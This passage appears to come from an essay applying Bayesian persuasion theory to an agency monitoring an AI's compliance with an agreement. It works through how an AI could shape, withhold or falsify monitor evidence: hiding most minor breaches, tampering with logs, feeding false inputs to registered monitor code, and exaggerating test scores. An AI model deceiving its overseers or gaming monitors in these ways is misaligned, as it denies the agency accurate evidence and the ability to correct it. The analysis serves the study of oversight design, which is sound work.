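The politician sets her policy at the value of ω that she expects after reading the study. When the lobbyist's payoff is multiplied out, only one term depends on the study's design, (2α − 1) times the square of her expectation. This term is convex when α is above one half, so he commissions a study that reveals everything. When α is below one half, the term is concave and he commissions no study. At exactly one half, every study gives him the same expected payoff.

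Under full disclosure, policy moves one for one with ω, and with no study it doesn't move at all. The lobbyist would like it to move at the rate α, so he chooses the option whose rate is closer to α. A lobbyist with α = 0.8 funds a study that fully reveals ω, even if ω* is enormous. He would like a more extreme policy on average, but no study can change the average, because the politician's expectations average to the prior expectation.

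An AI with a strong but constant bias might therefore be more forthcoming than one whose aims look moderate but ignore the facts. But the lobbyist's all-or-nothing choice depends on the politician's policy adjusting smoothly. An agency that must either continue or suspend gets partial evidence instead. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that industry-funded studies often favor the industry. They suggest that if such studies benefit their sponsors, the audience may not be fully rational, the sponsor may be unable to commit to reporting honestly, or the payoffs may differ from those in the example.

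Bringing the two sides' interests closer never hurts the sender, but Kamenica and Gentzkow find that it can lead him to give more or less information. In the running example, which effect occurs depends on whose interests change.

A receiver who needs less convincing gets less evidence from the sender. Suppose the agency's preferences move closer to the AI's, so that it loses 4 points instead of 9 by continuing with a violator. Its threshold falls to 0.8, and the AI clears 37.5 percent of violators, up from 16.7 percent. If the loss falls to 1 point, the prior of 0.6 already exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the AI reveals nothing.

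Now suppose instead that the AI adds ρ times the agency's payoff to its own. Continuing with a violator is then worth 1 − 9ρ to the AI. As long as ρ is below 1/9, this is positive and the AI's best design stays the same. Once ρ passes 1/9, the AI no longer wants the agency to continue with violators, and full disclosure is best. So ρ could rise from zero to almost 1/9 without any change in the evidence the AI supplies, and an observer who looked only at that evidence would not see that the AI had come to care more about the agency's interests.

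*The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2022) studies this second kind of change in general, for senders whose payoff depends only on the receiver's average estimate. It shows that giving the receiver's payoff a fixed positive weight never leads the sender to choose strictly less informative evidence. This result fails if the sender's concern for the receiver has diminishing returns, so that he minds her bad outcomes more than he values her good ones. At a prior of 0.95, silence gives the agency an expected payoff of 0.5 in every case, while full disclosure gives it 1 in most cases and 0 after an alarm. A sender who cared mainly about avoiding the 0 might stay silent for the agency's sake.

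Curello and Sinander also consider changes in the prior, which can represent a sender becoming able to find out more about the state. They prove that no such change makes every sender disclose more, even among senders with simple S-shaped payoff curves. Giving an AI better instruments for examining its own conduct would therefore not reliably give the agency better evidence.

### Prices for problems that nobody can draw

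With two states, a belief is a single number, so the sender's payoff can be drawn as a curve. With three states the curve becomes a surface, and with more it can't be drawn. If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's expected state, it can be plotted against that expectation, but the concave closure of this plot may be higher than the payoff the sender can achieve. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a state that is −1, 0 or 1 and a sender whose payoff is the square of the receiver's expectation. The concave closure equals 1 everywhere, but the sender can always get 1 only if the receiver always becomes certain that the state is −1 or certain that it is 1, which is impossible if the state is sometimes 0.

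Economists often use duality, a method from linear programming that solves a maximisation problem by solving a matching minimisation problem. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019) explain it in *The Persuasion Duality* with a story about a producer. The states are raw materials, and the prior is the amount of each that the producer owns. Each belief is a production process that combines the states in the proportions the belief assigns them and earns the sender's payoff at that belief. A wholesaler wants to buy all the materials for as little as possible, but his prices must be high enough that no process earns more than its ingredients would sell for.

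In the running example, the producer owns 0.6 units of compliance and 0.4 of violation. The wholesaler offers 10/9 per unit of compliance and nothing for violation, for a total of 2/3. The process "belief of 0.9" earns 1, and its ingredients would sell for 0.9 × 10/9 = 1, so the producer does equally well by selling them. No process earns more than its ingredients would sell for, so no design can earn more than 2/3. These prices are the heights at μ = 1 and μ = 0 of the straight line μ/0.9 used earlier. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that suitable prices always exist when the number of states is finite, even when there are too many states to graph.

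Prices can also be used to check whether a design is the sender's best and, if it isn't, to find where it falls short. A design is optimal only if every belief it produces earns as much as the compliance it uses is worth. The cruder monitor, which clears 90 percent of compliant AIs and 10 percent of violators, leads the agency to continue 58 percent of the time. Its alarms use 0.06 units of compliance, worth 0.067, and earn nothing. Its all clears use compliance worth 0.6 and earn 0.58. The two shortfalls add up to 0.087, the gap between 0.58 and the optimal 2/3.

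The same test shows exactly when full disclosure is best for the sender. Each state's price must equal the sender's payoff when the receiver is certain of that state, and the sender's payoff at every other belief must be no higher than the average of these prices weighted by that belief. In the running example that average is μ, and the condition fails only for beliefs from 0.9 up to just below 1, where the AI's payoff of 1 exceeds μ. Full disclosure isn't best for the AI because the agency will continue without being certain.

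An example with three states shows what the method adds. Suppose the AI complies with probability 0.6, commits a minor breach with probability 0.3 and commits a serious breach with probability 0.1. Continuing gives the agency 1, −3 and −19 respectively. The AI's best design clears all the compliant cases, two thirds of the minor breaches and none of the serious ones, so the agency continues 80 percent of the time. We can confirm that no design does better by setting prices of 4/3 for compliance and 0 for either breach. The expected price is then 0.6 × 4/3 = 0.8, which matches the design's result. The prices are high enough because the agency continues only when it thinks compliance is at least 75 percent likely, and at those beliefs the expected price is at least 1.

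In this example, the AI reports every serious breach because hiding one would take as much cover as hiding more than six minor ones. An agency that saw these prompt reports could easily conclude that the AI reported everything, when it was hiding most of the minor breaches.

*Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2022) assigns a value to the receiver's willingness to follow a recommendation. Assigning a state to an action is then worth the sender's direct payoff plus the value of the effect on that willingness. The same method works in the original two-state example, where one point of the agency's expected payoff is worth 1/9 to the AI. Clearing a compliant AI earns 1 and adds a point, for a total of 10/9. Clearing a violator earns 1 but uses up nine points, for a total of 0.

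Kolotilin and colleagues study receivers who choose a point on a scale and have a single best point for each belief. They find that the sender never needs a report that mixes more than two states. They cite a surprising example of the best pairing from Goldstein and Leitner's model of bank stress tests, in which the regulator puts the weakest banks it wants investors to fund in the same category as the strongest.

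The sender can't always merge reports that lead to the same action if the receiver is cautious. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (Chen, 2026) studies a receiver who judges an action by the average of its worst outcomes, as a regulator worried about rare disasters might. Suppose the agency averages the worst half of outcomes, and suspending is worth 0. After one report, the agency knows that continuing will yield 0. After another, continuing has a 25 percent chance of −10 and a 75 percent chance of +10, so the worst half again averages 0. The agency is willing to continue after either report. But if the two reports were equally likely and the sender merged them, the worst half would average −2.5 and the agency would suspend. Chen shows that the sender can still find the best design efficiently by tracking both the action it recommends and which outcomes make up the bad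 tail.

Finding the exact best design can be very hard in large problems. Kamenica reports a proof by Dughmi and Xu that in general this task belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast solution. This difficulty is little comfort to the agency, because Dughmi and Xu also give a fast method that comes as close to the best payoff as the sender likes, if the receiver will accept recommendations very slightly worse for her than her best action.

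## Agreements with many separate terms

The running example treats compliance as a single fact, but a real agreement with an AI would probably have many terms. It might cap the AI's computing power, forbid it to copy itself and require it to keep certain logs, and the AI could honour some of these and break others. The state is then a list of yes-or-no facts, one per term. Ten terms give 1,024 possible states, too many to draw the concave closure. The usual alternative is to work with recommended actions instead of beliefs.

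### Recommendations that the receiver has reason to follow

Because a sender can merge reports, each report can simply recommend an action. The receiver follows a recommendation if, given that she received it, no other action would serve her better. Game theorists call this requirement an obedience constraint.

In the running example, let c be the probability that a compliant AI gets an "all clear" and v the probability that a violator gets one. The agency obeys an "all clear" if

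0.6c × 1 − 0.4v × 9 ≥ 0

which simplifies to v ≤ c/6. It obeys an alarm if the same expression, with 1 − c and 1 − v in place of c and v, is zero or less. The AI wants 0.6c + 0.4v to be as large as possible, so it chooses c = 1 and v = 1/6. This is the design that the earlier sections found by other routes.

Each expression here is a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so the problem is a linear program. Computers routinely solve very large linear programs. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, write the sender's general problem this way, with one unknown for every pair of a state and a recommended action. But the program becomes hard to solve as the number of terms grows. If the agency gives a separate verdict on each of n terms, there are 2ⁿ possible actions and 2ⁿ possible states, which makes 4ⁿ unknowns. That is about a million for 10 terms and more than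 10¹⁸ for 30.

Obedience constraints also work when several people act on the evidence. In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) define a Bayes correlated equilibrium as a rule that recommends an action to each person, where everyone does best by following their own recommendation. These rules cover every outcome a designer could bring about by deciding who learns what.

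An example in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) shows how much private reports can help the sender. Suppose a project is good with probability 0.1. Nine reviewers each approve it if it is at least as likely to be good as bad, and the sender needs only one approval. If all nine see the same report, the sender gets an approval at most 20 percent of the time. If he can report to each reviewer privately, he always gets one. He sends everyone a favourable report when the project is good, and sends one to a single reviewer, picked at random, when it is bad. A reviewer with a favourable report then gives the project an even chance of being good. The scheme works only if the reviewers don't compare their reports.

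### What the AI gains, the agency mostly loses

In the model of Yachbes and Tardos, the agency judges each of n terms "kept" or "broken" and scores a point for every correct verdict. Its threshold on each term is therefore one half, like the judge's in the courtroom example. The AI scores a point for every term the agency judges kept, even if the AI broke it.

For a single term, the two scores (the agency's first) add up as follows.

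| | Agency judges it kept | Agency judges it broken |
|---|---|---|
| AI kept the term | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| AI broke the term | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The total is never more than 2 for a term the AI kept or 1 for a term it broke. Let P be the number of terms that the AI keeps on average. Then under any evidence design,

agency's payoff + AI's payoff ≤ n + P

No evidence design can change P, so the more the AI secures, the less the agency can get. Yachbes and Tardos can therefore cap the agency's payoff by showing that the AI always has a fairly good design.

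The AI looks at the true pattern of kept and broken terms, draws a second pattern independently from the prior, and reports both without saying which is real. Both patterns come from the same prior, so the agency gives each an even chance of being the real one. If a term is kept in only one of the patterns, the agency's probability that it was kept is exactly one half, which is enough for it to judge the term kept. It judges a term broken only when the term is broken in both patterns. If the AI keeps a term with probability p, the agency therefore judges it kept with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p².

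If that term were the only one and the threshold were one half, the most the AI could get from it would be 2p, or 1 if p is above one half. At p = 0.3 this ceiling is 0.6, and the pair report yields 0.51. The pair report always yields at least the midpoint between p and the ceiling. It exceeds the midpoint by p(½ − p) when p is one half or less, and by (1 − p)(2p − 1)/2 when p is more than one half.

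Let M be the sum of the ceilings over all n terms. The AI's best payoff is then at least (M + P)/2, and putting this into the trade-off gives

agency's payoff ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2 = n − (M − P)/2

Without evidence, the agency would choose the likelier verdict on each term and be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. This probability equals the gap between the term's ceiling and p, so M − P is the average number of mistakes the agency would make from the prior alone. The AI's best design can remove at most half of them. On average, an agency relying on the prior gets at least as many verdicts right as wrong, so removing half of its mistakes raises its payoff to at most 3/2 of what the prior alone gives.

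### Why the agency may gain nothing

The figure of 3/2 is a maximum, and the agency's gain can be zero. Suppose an agreement has two independent terms, and the AI keeps each with probability 0.3. The prior and the threshold are the same as in the courtroom example, so the AI can use the prosecutor's design for each term. For each term, the agency then has a 60 percent chance of judging it kept and a 70 percent chance of being right, which gives the AI 1.2 and the agency 1.4 in total. The agency would also get 1.4 with no evidence, by judging both terms broken. Under the prosecutor's design, the two payoffs add up to 2.6, the most that the trade-off allows.

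The same happens with any number of independent terms, because the AI can reach the ceiling on each one separately. Yachbes and Tardos also show that weak links between terms help the agency only a little. If every pattern has at least 1 − η times the probability it would have under independence, the agency gains at most ηn correct verdicts across n terms, or one for 20 terms and η = 0.05.

Stronger links between terms can help the agency more because the AI can't always obscure whether one term was kept without revealing whether another was. In Yachbes and Tardos's six-term example, only six patterns are possible. Writing 1 for a kept term and 0 for a broken one, 010111 has probability 0.3, 001000 and 111000 have 0.2 each, and 100110, 100011 and 100101 have 0.1 each. The AI designs its reports so that each one leaves two equally likely patterns.

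| Terms the report recommends judging kept | How often | Patterns behind the report | Correct verdicts on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 6 | 0.2 | 100101, 100110 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.4 | 001000, 010111 | 3.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0.2 | 100011, 111000 | 4 |
| All six | 0.2 | 010111, 111000 | 3.5 |

The first report leaves the agency uncertain about terms 5 and 6, but its two patterns agree on the other four, so the agency learns those for certain. Over all four reports, the agency gets 3.9 verdicts right on average, compared with 3.1 from the prior alone. The ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26. The AI gets 5, which is 0.8 below the sum of its ceilings, 5.8. This shortfall equals the agency's gain, as it always does when the agency never judges a kept term broken. Otherwise, the agency's gain is smaller than the shortfall.

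Yachbes and Tardos prove that no design gives the AI more than 5, and the example shows that 5/4 can't be a general cap. The maximum ratio lies between 39/31 and 3/2, and they leave its exact value open.

Even this gain depends on the AI choosing, among the designs that are best for itself, the one that is best for the agency. Yachbes and Tardos measure the receiver's outcome under that assumption. In the six-term example, every term except the third has a prior of exactly one half. If the AI revealed nothing and the agency resolved ties in the AI's favour, the agency would judge those five terms kept and the AI would again get 5. The AI is therefore indifferent between revealing nothing, which gives the agency 3.1, and a design that gives the agency 3.9.

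Links between terms can also fail to help the agency. If a single disposition decides whether the AI keeps every term or breaks every term, the agreement has in effect one term and the agency gains nothing. The agency also gains nothing when there are only two terms, because however they are linked, the AI can mix the four possible patterns of keeping and breaking them to reach both ceilings.

### How well the model fits a real agreement

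A threshold of one half is low for a decision about a powerful AI. At the running example's threshold of 0.9, the pair report works badly for the AI, because the agency no longer accepts a term as kept when it is kept in only one of the two patterns. With a prior of 0.6 for each term, the agency would judge a term kept 36 percent of the time, although the AI's ceiling is 67 percent. The proof of the 3/2 cap therefore doesn't carry over. There would also be no ratio to calculate, since an agency with payoffs of 1, −9 and 0 has an expected payoff of 0 from the prior alone. The result for independent terms still holds, because the AI can reach its ceiling on each term and leave the agency with no gain.

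The agency might also have to make one decision about the whole agreement. Suppose it believes that the AI has kept each of ten independent terms with probability 0.9. Each term alone meets the threshold, but the probability that the AI kept all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. An agency that wants every term kept should treat "all kept" as the state, which reduces the problem to the single-fact example.

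Assuming equal weights matters less if both sides care about the same terms to the same degree, because multiplying both payoffs on a term by the same number leaves the proof intact. If the weights differ, the agency could gain more than the cap. An AI that doesn't care how the agency judges a term loses nothing by disclosing the truth about it. If that term has an even chance of being kept and is the only one the agency cares about, disclosure doubles the agency's payoff. But accurate reports on terms that don't matter to the AI are weak evidence of how it reports on the others.

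### How hard the best design is to compute

Finding the best evidence can be difficult even for a capable sender. Yachbes and Tardos point out that one person judging many terms is equivalent to many people each making a yes-or-no decision after seeing the same public report. For that setting, Dughmi and Xu prove that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the sender's best payoff is NP-hard, even if the sender only wants as many yeses as possible. A fast method for all such cases would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. In the cases they build, some pairs of decisions exclude each other, so finding a report that wins many yeses is equivalent to finding a large set of points in a network with no two joined.

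However, the proof relies on receivers whose losses from a wrong yes vary greatly between states. In the model with a threshold of one half, the pair report gives the AI at least three quarters of its best payoff, because M can't be more than twice P. Producing the report takes one random draw from the prior.

The problem also becomes easier when few patterns are possible. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (Xu, 2019) shows that a sender can find the exact optimum efficiently if the number of states is fixed, however many yes-or-no decisions there are. With three possible patterns, the agency's beliefs form a triangle, and each term's threshold is a line across it. Twenty lines divide a triangle into at most 211 regions, so the AI has to consider at most 211 combinations of verdicts instead of about a million.

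When the receiver picks one action from a list, the difficulty of the sender's problem depends on how the actions' payoffs are distributed. If the payoffs are independent and follow the same distribution, Dughmi and Xu give a fast exact method. If they are independent but follow different distributions, Kamenica reports that calculating the sender's best payoff is intractable. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether a sender could still produce the right report for each state without calculating that payoff. Their approximate method, which works for any distribution, draws a sample of states from the prior, adds the true state to it and solves the linear program for that sample only.

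The method works only if the receiver accepts recommendations that are nearly best for him. A receiver who might choose any other nearly best action is harder to steer. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) gives an example with two actions and three states in which a sender who only recommends actions gets at most half of what he could get with other reports.

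Other conditions can make the sender's task harder. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) shows that when the number of different reports is limited, it is NP-hard for the sender to come within any constant factor of his best payoff. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) shows that the same is true when he doesn't know the receiver's payoffs, unless he can offer a menu of evidence designs and ask the receiver to state her type. An agency that told the AI exactly how it weighed each term could therefore be removing the hardest part of the AI's task.

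All these results describe worst cases, and an AI that computes far better than the agency may find a good design without finding the best one. To check that a recommendation is worth following, the agency must add up the probability of that report over every pattern that could have produced it, and 30 terms have more than a billion patterns. The guarantee that evidence can't lower the receiver's expected payoff applies only if the receiver can complete this calculation. The pair report is unusually easy to evaluate because the agency compares only two patterns, but the agency must trust that the AI drew the second one from the prior.

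## When the AI can falsify its reports

In the earlier sections, the AI chose the evidence design but reported every result truthfully. Under the AI's best design, only violators trigger alarms, and a violator could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by reporting "all clear" instead. The design persuades the agency only because the AI can't falsify the report in this way.

### What might hold a sender to the truth

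Besides the prosecutor's legal duty, registered trials and the public taste test, Kamenica and Gentzkow defend commitment by citing organisations that bind themselves by contract or reputation, such as a firm that fixes in advance what it will ask in performance reviews. They also mention senders who can't avoid knowing everything but publish a rule for how much they reveal, such as a school that grades in broad bands.

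Their upper limit on the sender's gain holds even without commitment because of Bayes plausibility. Whatever messages the sender uses, a rational receiver's posteriors average to the prior, and a sender with commitment could announce a design that produces the same posteriors. In the running example, an AI free to falsify everything therefore can't get a rational agency to continue more than two times in three. The limit applies only if the agency correctly anticipates the falsification. If the AI always sent "all clear" and the agency believed it, the agency would continue every time and lose 3 points per arrangement.

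Some justifications for assuming that the sender can commit are weaker than others when the sender is a superintelligence. A legal duty to disclose constrains the sender if a court can discover what was hidden and impose a penalty that matters to the sender. Reputation constrains the sender if others can discover violations and the sender wants to keep dealing with them. An AI that could gain enough from a single violation to stop needing human cooperation would have little reason to protect its reputation.

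Registration is more promising. The designer of a drug trial submits the design to the US Food and Drug Administration before gathering any data, and departing from it invalidates the study. An AI could similarly deposit its monitor's code with a third party before the agreement begins. The agency could then detect a change to the monitor, but a violator could leave the code unchanged and feed it false inputs.

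Collina and colleagues interpret commitment as fixing the model's weights. That interpretation has a similar gap, because the fixed weights might implement a rule of falsifying reports after a violation.

That leaves tests whose results the receiver observes directly. Kamenica and Gentzkow's other example, besides the taste test, is a software maker that offers a limited trial version. Inspectors can likewise count the chips in a data centre without relying on the AI's report. But such tests work only for facts that people can observe and interpret without the AI's help, and a trial version shows only how a system behaves during the trial.

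### Messages that cost nothing

If none of these defences works, the AI can report anything once it knows whether it complied. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case in 1982, and economists call such messages cheap talk.

If one message made the agency more likely to continue than another, the AI would send the more persuasive one whether or not it had complied, and would never send the other. So the agency must be equally likely to continue after every message the AI sends. The posteriors after those messages average to 0.6, so at least one of them is 0.6 or lower, and the agency suspends after that one. It must then suspend after all of them. The messages could still move the agency's belief a little, perhaps to 0.5 or 0.7, because the AI has no reason to prefer one over another, but they can't move it to 0.9.

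A sender with commitment can join any two points on the graph of the AI's payoff against the agency's belief with a straight line. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) gives the equivalent rule for cheap talk, which is that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action can use only flat lines, because with a sloped line he would always send the message with the higher payoff. In the running example, the payoff jumps once, from 0 to 1, so no flat line improves on saying nothing.

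Cheap talk can work in other problems. Suppose an AI is suited to exactly one of two jobs, and the agency will assign it a job only if 90 percent sure the AI is suited to that job. If the AI wants a job but doesn't care which, it gains nothing by lying, and the agency can believe it. Shared interests also help. An AI that gave the agency's payoff more than a ninth as much weight as its own would prefer suspension after a violation, so it would report the violation honestly. Cheap talk fails in the running example because compliant AIs want the agency to continue just as much as violating AIs do.

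### Reports that are genuine most of the time

A real monitoring system would probably fall somewhere between full commitment and cheap talk. In Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin's model, the sender publicly announces an evidence design. With probability c, which they call the sender's credibility, the report follows that design. Otherwise the sender learns the state and sends whatever message he likes. The receiver knows c and sees the message, but can't tell whether the design produced it.

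In the running example, a compliant AI gets an "all clear" either way. A violator that controls its own report will always choose "all clear". If the announced design clears a share v of violators, the share that ends up with an "all clear" is

cv + (1 − c)

The agency continues only if this is at most 1/6, the same limit as before. The AI's best announcement is therefore v = 1 − 5/(6c). At c = 1 this gives 1/6, and as c falls the AI has to announce a stricter monitor to make up for its tampering. At c = 5/6 it has to announce full disclosure, and below 5/6 no announcement is strict enough for the agency to continue.

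| Chance that the report is genuine | Share of violators the announced design clears | Share of violators actually cleared | Posterior after "all clear" | AI's payoff | Agency's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7.4% | 16.7% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5/6 | 0% | 16.7% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

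The AI's payoff is 2/3 when its credibility is at least 5/6, and drops to zero just below that. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They show that one occurs at some prior and some level of credibility unless revealing the truth would get the sender his favourite outcome in every state.

For a prior p and a threshold q above it, the lowest credibility at which the AI can persuade the agency is

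(q − p) / (q(1 − p))

The minimum probability that a report is genuine equals the share of violators that must receive alarms under the AI's best design with full commitment. With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.9, reports must be genuine 95 percent of the time. If the prior is 0.8, 56 percent is enough. With a prior of 0.6, raising the threshold to 0.99 raises the requirement to 98.5 percent, and an agency that demanded certainty would trust only a channel that the AI could never tamper with. Lipnowski and colleagues prove a general version, in which small imperfections in commitment are harmless to the sender exactly when he can win his favourite action without ruling out any state. This condition holds for almost all payoffs, so a slightly corruptible monitor is usually nearly as useful to the sender as a perfect one.

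### Who benefits from a log that nobody can alter

An AI whose reports are genuine 80 percent of the time gets nothing. If it could raise that share to 5/6, its payoff would jump to 2/3, so it has a strong interest in recording equipment that it can't alter and might offer to pay for it. The offer would reveal little about the AI's honesty, because an AI that doesn't yet know whether it will comply gains from such equipment either way. Its payoff stops rising once the share reaches 5/6, so it has no reason to improve the equipment beyond that point.

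The agency's payoff is zero in every row of the table because the AI announces a looser design when reports are more trustworthy, which brings the share of violators cleared back to 1/6. The agency would benefit from trustworthy reports if it could also choose the design. If it imposed full disclosure, its payoff would be 0.6 − 3.6(1 − c), which is 0.24 when reports are genuine 90 percent of the time and 0.42 at 95 percent. Securing the logs therefore benefits the agency much more if the AI doesn't decide what they record.

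In some problems the receiver gains when the sender becomes less credible. Lipnowski and colleagues give the example of a head of state who wants a firm to invest in her country and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm makes the large investment when it thinks a good economy is at least 75 percent likely, and doesn't invest when it thinks a bad economy is at least 75 percent likely.

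With full credibility, the leader's best report leaves the firm's belief at either 3/4 or 1/4. If a large investment counts as 2 and a small one as 1, the firm invests 1.5 on average. Its expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the leader can interfere one time in three, the firm no longer makes the large investment after a "good" verdict from that report. She has to commission a fully revealing report instead, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

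The firm gains because the bad news was vague under full credibility. At a belief of 1/4 it was still willing to make a small investment, but with a fully revealing report it knows when to make none. The agency in the running example can't gain this way, because its alarms already identify violators for certain. Lipnowski and colleagues note that lower credibility doesn't help the receiver when, as in this example, each report either reveals the state or brings the sender his best result. An agency with a third option, such as continuing under restrictions, might gain as the firm does.

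### When the agency misjudges the AI's credibility

All of this assumes the agency knows how often reports are genuine. Suppose it believes the figure is 95 percent, and the AI announces the matching design, but reports are genuine only 80 percent of the time. About 30 percent of violators would get an "all clear". The agency would still continue after each one and would lose 0.47 points per arrangement on average. For a superintelligence, the agency's estimate would have to cover methods of tampering that nobody has thought of, so it could easily be too high.

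Average credibility could also mislead the agency. In an extension of the model, Lipnowski and colleagues let credibility depend on the state. In the running example only the violators' credibility matters, because a compliant AI would send an "all clear" anyway. Suppose an audit finds that 90 percent of all logs are genuine. If compliant AIs never tamper, then only 75 percent of violators' logs are genuine, and at least a quarter of violators get an "all clear". The probability that an AI with an "all clear" is compliant is then at most 0.86, so the agency should suspend even though average credibility is well above 5/6.

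The AI's payoff of 2/3 also assumes that the two sides play the equilibrium that is best for the AI. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a companion paper by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, notes that this assumption is less convincing when the sender's commitment is weak. At a credibility of 0.84, the agency could distrust every report in equilibrium, even if the AI announced full disclosure. If the agency always suspends, an AI that controls its report is indifferent among messages, and might send alarms after complying and all clears after a violation. The posterior probability of compliance after an "all clear" would then be 0.887, which justifies the distrust. Once credibility passes 6/7, the AI can exclude this outcome by announcing a slightly stricter design than the one in the table.

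### Checking only the frequencies

The agency might not see how the monitor works but could still count its results. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study a sender who is committed only to what the receiver can observe, which is how often each message is sent. He can secretly switch to any test that keeps those frequencies the same. If the AI announces that two thirds of arrangements will get an "all clear", two thirds must get one, but the AI can change which ones do.

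In the running example the AI gets 1 from every "all clear", whoever receives it, so it has no motive to switch. This is weak protection, because it has no motive to keep to the announced design either. Suppose that continuing is worth 2 to a violator, perhaps because it needs time to finish something it is hiding, and still 1 to a compliant AI. Under the announced design the AI expects 0.73. It would expect 1.07 if it instead cleared every violator and gave the remaining all clears to compliant AIs. The agency would count the same number of all clears, but only 40 percent of them would go to compliant AIs. A rational agency would foresee this and ignore the monitor.

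Lin and Liu find that credible persuasion is impossible under adverse selection, where the parties keenest on a deal are the ones the other side should avoid. It is possible in some other settings, such as a study they discuss of physicians' recommendations, in which patients face a yes-or-no choice and both sides gain more from treatment when it is more appropriate. There, observing how often physicians recommend treatment is enough to make persuasion credible, and the usual commitment assumption does no harm. The agency's case is closer to adverse selection if violators have more to gain from continuing than compliant AIs do.

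### When falsifying has a price

Falsifying might also cost the AI something, such as computing power or the risk of exposure. According to *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023), Nguyen and Tan study a sender whose messages have costs that depend on both the message and the state, and these costs make the sender more credible. If a false "all clear" costs a violator more than the 1 it gains, the violator will send an alarm, and the agency will learn the truth even without commitment.

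Suppose the cost is lower, at 0.4. If the agency always continued after an "all clear", every violator would forge one, and the agency would do better to suspend. In equilibrium, one violator in six forges an "all clear", and the agency continues after 40 percent of the "all clear" reports it receives. The agency's payoff is zero again. Violators also get zero, because forging costs as much as it earns on average. Compliant AIs get 0.4, so they too would prefer forgery to be expensive.

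*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez‐Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies tests designed by the receiver's side when the other party can secretly falsify the test's input at a cost. The true state is a point on a scale, and the receiver wants to approve everyone above a baseline. The best test for the receiver sets the passing mark above that baseline and gives those below the baseline some chance of approval, so that they have less reason to falsify.

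Suppose an AI's conduct scores between 0 and 65, and the agency wants to approve only AIs that score at least 60. Approval gives the AI a payoff of 1, and each point of exaggeration reduces that payoff by 0.1. If the passing mark is 60, every AI that scores between 50 and 60 exaggerates and passes. If the mark is 65, only those above 55 do. These include AIs between 60 and 65, whose exaggeration doesn't harm the agency because it wants to approve them. Perez‐Richet and Skreta call such exaggeration productive falsification.

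The pass mark can't go higher than 65, so the agency has to deter AIs between 55 and 60 from falsifying in some other way. An AI at 57 would lose 0.8 by falsifying its score to 65 and gain 1 from approval, for a net gain of 0.2. If the agency approves an AI that honestly reports 57 with probability 0.2, the AI does equally well by being honest. If the agency sets the approval probability this way for every score between 55 and 60, it approves these AIs a quarter of the time on average. Otherwise, they would all falsify their scores to 65 and be approved.

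The test works less well the easier it is to falsify results. If each point of exaggeration reduced the AI's payoff by only 0.01, the AI could still gain by claiming almost 100 unearned points, and no pass mark on this scale would stop it from passing. An AI that understands the instruments better than their builders do might be able to falsify results that easily. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that technology for detecting falsification improves the best test, because the designer can lower the value of a result that looks suspicious. To use this technology, the designer needs more possible results than pass and fail.

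### Commitment in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested whether paid volunteers respond to commitment as the theory predicts. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds two blue balls and one red. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Before the draw, the sender sets how often each message will follow each colour, and the receiver sees these settings. After the draw, the sender may secretly revise the message, and the revision takes effect with a known probability. The experiment's equivalent of c is 1 minus that probability.

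In a 2019 version of their paper, Fréchette and colleagues report 24 sessions with 384 participants, who each played 25 rounds in a fixed role. They set commitment at 20, 80 or 100 percent. Senders could lie in half the sessions and could only withhold the truth in the other half. They measured communication by the correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess, which is 0 when the receiver learns nothing useful and 1 when she always guesses correctly.

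When senders could lie, the theory predicts a correlation of 0 at 20 percent commitment and 0.5 at both 80 and 100 percent. The prediction changes at 50 percent, by the same formula that gives 5/6 in the running example. As predicted, senders revealed more in the public settings than in the secret revisions, and receivers responded more to the settings when commitment was higher. Communication also increased with commitment, though by less than predicted. When senders could only withhold information, communication fell as commitment rose, as the theory predicts.

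A separate group of 70 participants played a simpler game with full commitment and only two messages. Senders' settings would have given a perfectly rational receiver a correlation of 0.41 on average, compared with the predicted 0.5. Senders' choices varied widely, with about 35 percent resembling the predicted mixture of truth and lies and 24 percent revealing almost nothing.

Receivers were less consistent. They guessed red 57 percent of the time when the evidence made red at least as likely as blue, and 11 percent of the time when it didn't. The wording of the message also mattered: when the evidence favoured blue, they guessed red 21 percent of the time after the message "red" but only 5 percent after the message "blue". In two other experiments, by Nguyen and by Au and Li, receivers whose evidence was exactly balanced made the guess that suited the sender only about half the time. The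 running example assumes that they always do, so an AI facing people like these would have to offer somewhat stronger evidence than the model predicts.

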